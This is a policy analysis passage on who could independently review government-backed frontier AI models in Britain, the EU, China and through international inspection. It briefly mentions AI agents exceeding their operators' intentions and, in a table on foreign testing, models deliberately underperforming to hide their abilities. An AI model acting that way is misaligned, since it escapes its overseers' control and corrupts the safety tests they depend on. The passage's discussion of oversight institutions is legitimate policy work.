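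Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Until the summer of 2026, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also housed Sovereign AI, a unit that builds domestic AI capability. The OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) describes the unit as a government fund chaired by a venture capitalist. The same cabinet minister was therefore responsible for testing frontier models and for financing British AI companies.

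Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department in July. AISI, AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use AI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), which does not mention Sovereign AI. Two weeks later, ministers had not confirmed where the old department's teams would go, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

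Since then the Cabinet Office has announced Sovereign AI's deals, usually together with other departments. In November it announced an investment in the chip designer Fractile, described in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Kanishka Narayan both presents the fund's winners and reports AISI's findings to Parliament. So AISI, the tester, and Sovereign AI, the investor, still seem to share a minister, though no published document establishes who formally runs the fund.

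They have also shared senior people. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She is now the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which drives the government's AI strategy. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked her for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, the areas Britain has set aside for data centres. This overlap probably gets AISI's warnings heard at the top of government, but it would also make it awkward for the institute to oppose a project its own leaders had helped plan.

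#### Has AISI tested a government model?

AISI does not appear to have published a test of any model that the British state built or adapted for its armed forces. It may have done such work in secret, since it has a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute (2025) criticised that partnership as a turn towards military uses.

The nearest public example of a safety review of a government-sponsored model is a test of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found that their hacking skills were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. Several Chinese city governments have invested in Zhipu, which develops GLM. AISI could test the models without permission because anyone can download their weights.

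Britain may soon have a case of its own. The British company Cosine plans to train a frontier model, Lumen Sovereign, on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) lists the bank HSBC and the arms manufacturer BAE among Cosine's partners. AISI could ask to examine the model, but Cosine could refuse. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that AISI has no statutory right to see any model. The ten gaps it identified include weak controls on training and internal use, and the lack of a power to stop a deployment. But the government could make an AISI test a condition of using Isambard-AI, which it paid for, without passing a new law.

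AISI is highly competent, but it has no authority, and its access depends on goodwill. It also runs powerful models. Narayan told Parliament in his *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Because such accidents can happen at AISI too, its own experiments need review.

### The defence ministry checks itself

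The British armed forces' main rules on AI are in the Ministry of Defence's internal rulebook *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024). According to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, the ministry must develop and use AI lawfully and in line with five principles, including human responsibility and reliability. The rules cover safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life.

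Each of the ministry's main organisations chose one of its own leaders as a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the officers' first report. Each officer oversees compliance inside the organisation that appointed them (UK Defence Journal, 2025), so an officer who blocked a system could be blocking something close colleagues had asked for.

The ministry also has an AI ethics panel, with outside members such as Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. The minutes for September 2024 list one of the ministry's most senior civil servants as chair. By the 2025 report, the panel had met ten times and commented on draft policies and case studies, but it is only advisory and has no veto. Minutes from May 2024 describe assurance as running to ministers "and, ultimately, Parliament", but Parliament would struggle to judge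 individual decisions. The toolkit that project teams use to assess ethical risk was not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, part of a tool developed with the ministry's scientists.

New contracts will make the officers' work harder. In December Sovereign AI awarded £3.1 million to the defence company Arondite, whose software already runs missions for the Royal Navy and an air assault brigade. According to *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the project will let the forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. That reduces dependence on any one company, but each swap would need a new review.

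#### What Britain learned from an aircraft

The ministry has seen an internal safety case fail. In 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE had written a safety case for the aircraft, the ministry's project team had accepted it, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, largely because everyone involved assumed an aircraft with a thirty-year record was safe anyway.

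In response, the ministry created an aviation regulator separate from the people who buy and fly its aircraft. The regulator is part of the ministry but has its own staff and rules. Defence AI does not seem to have a comparable regulator.

Britain has gone further with nuclear weapons. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, a civilian body outside the defence ministry, licenses the sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield where Britain makes and maintains its warheads. It doesn't regulate the weapons' design, but it can enforce safety rules around them. In 2018 a court fined the company running the sites £1 million after the regulator prosecuted it. American weapons plants have never had a licensing regulator like this. The British example weakens the claim that secrecy rules out an outside regulator with real authority.

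### The European Union: a law that covers public bodies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The definition explicitly includes public authorities and agencies. A government body that released a frontier model would therefore have the same duties as a company. The main American bills do not clearly require this.

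The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private firm runs them. Member states are responsible for those systems. The Act does cover military systems that are also put to civilian use. If an army lends its planning software to a civilian rescue service, for example, the software comes under the Act. Likewise, a French company that sells a general-purpose model to the public must follow the Act's rules for that model even if the French army also uses it.

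The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It doesn't cover research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, although trials in real-world conditions can bring a system back under the Act. A general-purpose model that its developer uses only for internal processes may not count as being on the market, provided it isn't essential to a service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A ministry that kept a very capable model for internal use could therefore fall outside most of the Act.

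#### The Commission as funder and enforcer

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission also wants Europe to have its own frontier models. It is a main funder of EuroHPC, the partnership that buys Europe's public supercomputers, and it supports "AI factories" that give companies and researchers time on these machines. It is planning much bigger computing centres, called gigafactories. The EU pays for more than half of OpenEuroLLM, a €37 million project in which universities, companies and computing centres are building open language models. The AI Office itself has some units that handle safety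 and compliance and others that promote innovation.

The American Atomic Energy Commission had this combination of jobs before Congress abolished it in 1974. The European Commission's version is milder in one respect, because it pays for training but doesn't do it. The European Parliament can also dismiss the Commission, the Court of Justice can overturn its decisions, and 27 national governments act as a further check. But these bodies are better at restraining an aggressive regulator than at making a lenient one act. For example, the Court can cancel a fine far more easily than it can make the Commission fine a project the Commission funded.

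The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems used by the EU's own institutions and can fine those institutions, including the Commission. Parliament and the member governments jointly appoint the supervisor, and the Commission can't give the supervisor orders. This comes close to an independent check, although the AI Act's exceptions still apply and the office was created to protect personal data.

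#### A publicly funded model above the threshold

Suppose a group of universities wins EU money and computer time to train an open model with 400 billion parameters, as developers call a model's adjustable numbers, on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of calculation:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

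The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, and this model is well over that threshold. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that EuroHPC helped to buy, has about 24,000 AI chips. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the whole machine would pass the threshold in 12 days and finish training the model in about 43.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this model used 40 billion at a time, training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold. The Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities, but it would have to decide to do so.

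If the universities use the larger design, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will cross the threshold, which they could work out before training starts. Releasing the weights openly would not excuse them. They would have to test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. It is less clear how far these duties apply during the six weeks of training, because the Act exempts development before release, while the Commission's guidance treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

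If tests showed that the model gives substantial help with biological weapons, the AI Office could commission its own evaluation from outside experts and forbid the release. It would then have to announce that a flagship European model, which the Commission had funded and probably advertised, was too dangerous to publish. A panel of scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert, which makes the findings harder to dismiss quietly, but the Commission selects the panel and decides how to respond. Any order would also need to come before release, because withdrawing an open model does little once people have copied it.

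On the four tests, the AI Office has authority that AISI and CAISI lack, and it has a legal right of access. Its competence is still developing, and it is much more independent of an American company than of a project on JUPITER. If a defence ministry hired the same researchers to build a model solely for intelligence work, the AI Office would have no role.

### China: review before launch

The Chinese state supports AI as an investor, a customer and an owner of laboratories. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). City governments hold stakes in private developers. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own large models, as do the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen.

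The Cyberspace Administration of China decides which generative AI services may reach the public, a power no American tester has. Under rules in force since August 2023, a developer whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and has added hundreds since.

China's safety review mainly tests a model's answers. Official guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks, including content that undermines "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A model could pass and still be capable of breaking into a power company's computer systems. A 90%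 pass mark is suitable for rude or inaccurate answers but would be too low for instructions on making a pathogen.

The rules also do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A state laboratory's internal model or a model built for the army needs no registration.

Ethics reviews may reach further into China's state laboratories. Since December 2023, institutions doing sensitive research have needed ethics committees with some outside members, and outside experts must carry out a second review of certain projects. These include work on algorithms able to mobilise the public and on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. The rules require review before the work begins, but each institution appoints its own committee, and too few decisions are public to tell whether committees ever refuse an important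 project.

Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk. A national framework revised in September 2025 covers loss of control and help with weapons, but compliance is voluntary. Shanghai AI Laboratory has relevant expertise because it has published methods for testing frontier risks, but it also builds frontier models, so it would be reviewing its own work.

#### The military side

China's Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. Xi Jinping heads both the commission and the party. Outsiders learn about China's military AI mostly from purchasing notices and academic papers. A 2024 paper described how researchers, some of them at an army academy, had adapted an open model from the American company Meta to handle military intelligence.

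No public document seems to explain who must approve a frontier model for the Chinese army, or whether anyone can refuse. A capable internal reviewer may exist, as one did on the Manhattan Project, and foreigners would be unlikely to know. But because the party directs the ministries, the courts and the army, a Chinese reviewer cannot be independent of the sponsor when the party leadership wants a project. The lack of public information also makes it hard for other countries to tell how fast China is moving, which helps those who want to race.

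### Could a foreign institute do it?

The sponsor cannot dismiss a foreign reviewer's staff, but it can deny them access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) new models until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official gave the reason: "Because they're American companies."

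The administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that AISI regained access after 17 days and conclude that it can no longer take early access for granted. These were commercial models whose makers had been willing to share them. For a model in an American weapons laboratory, AISI would have to ask the US government itself, as the sponsor, for access.

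Asking hard questions would also carry risks. Britain relies on American intelligence, and an institute that embarrassed Washington over a government project might again be denied access to the companies' models.

The host's fears are reasonable too. An inspector who learns how capable a secret model is has information that every rival would want. How much the host reveals depends on how the inspector works.

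| What the foreign reviewer does | What it could find | What the host reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the safety case | Weak arguments and missing tests | A summary of the model's abilities |
| Questions the model remotely | Dangerous skills and some misbehaviour | The model's answers |
| Runs its own tests on the host's site and takes away only the result | More, including signs of deliberate underperformance | Little, if the host checks what leaves |
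| Receives the weights | Nearly everything a tester can find | The model |

Testing on the host's site looks like the best compromise. The reviewer would still have to trust the host government to supply the real model rather than a weaker version. Reliable ways to confirm which model is running would help, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that people in the industry want Britain to invest in them. They think AISI could be an "honest broker" because neither AI superpower owns it. Its free testing software, Inspect, is a practical start, since several national institutes already use it.

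Close allies have shared more dangerous secrets than those of frontier AI projects. Under a 1958 agreement, British and American weapons scientists exchange classified information about nuclear warhead design, so each side has people who can question the other's work. But each government decides what to share, and neither can halt the other's programme.

### International inspectors

Treaty bodies have inspected secret state programmes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors monitored the United States as it destroyed its declared chemical weapons, a job it finished in July 2023. Any member state can also demand a short-notice inspection of another's territory, during which the host may cover sensitive equipment. Apparently no member has demanded one, perhaps because accusing a government in public could harm the accuser politically and finding nothing would be embarrassing.

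Powerful states have protected themselves from full nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, and the American agreement excludes activities of direct national security significance. An AI agency on the same terms would leave out powerful states' national security models, which most need inspection.

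Existing AI bodies have even weaker powers. The United Nations has a panel of 40 scientists, but its mandate covers only non-military AI and it has no right to inspect anything. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which Britain, the EU and the United States have signed, excludes national defence.

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the MPs' committee has asked for evidence on using that year to secure a convention on AI safety. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also describes an opening to agree on guardrails against losing control of AI, but says American and Chinese participation is necessary. Neither country has an obvious reason to let foreigners judge whether its secret project is safe enough. Each might accept a narrower inspection if it wanted to prove, for example, that it had stopped a training run and that its rival could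 safely stop too.
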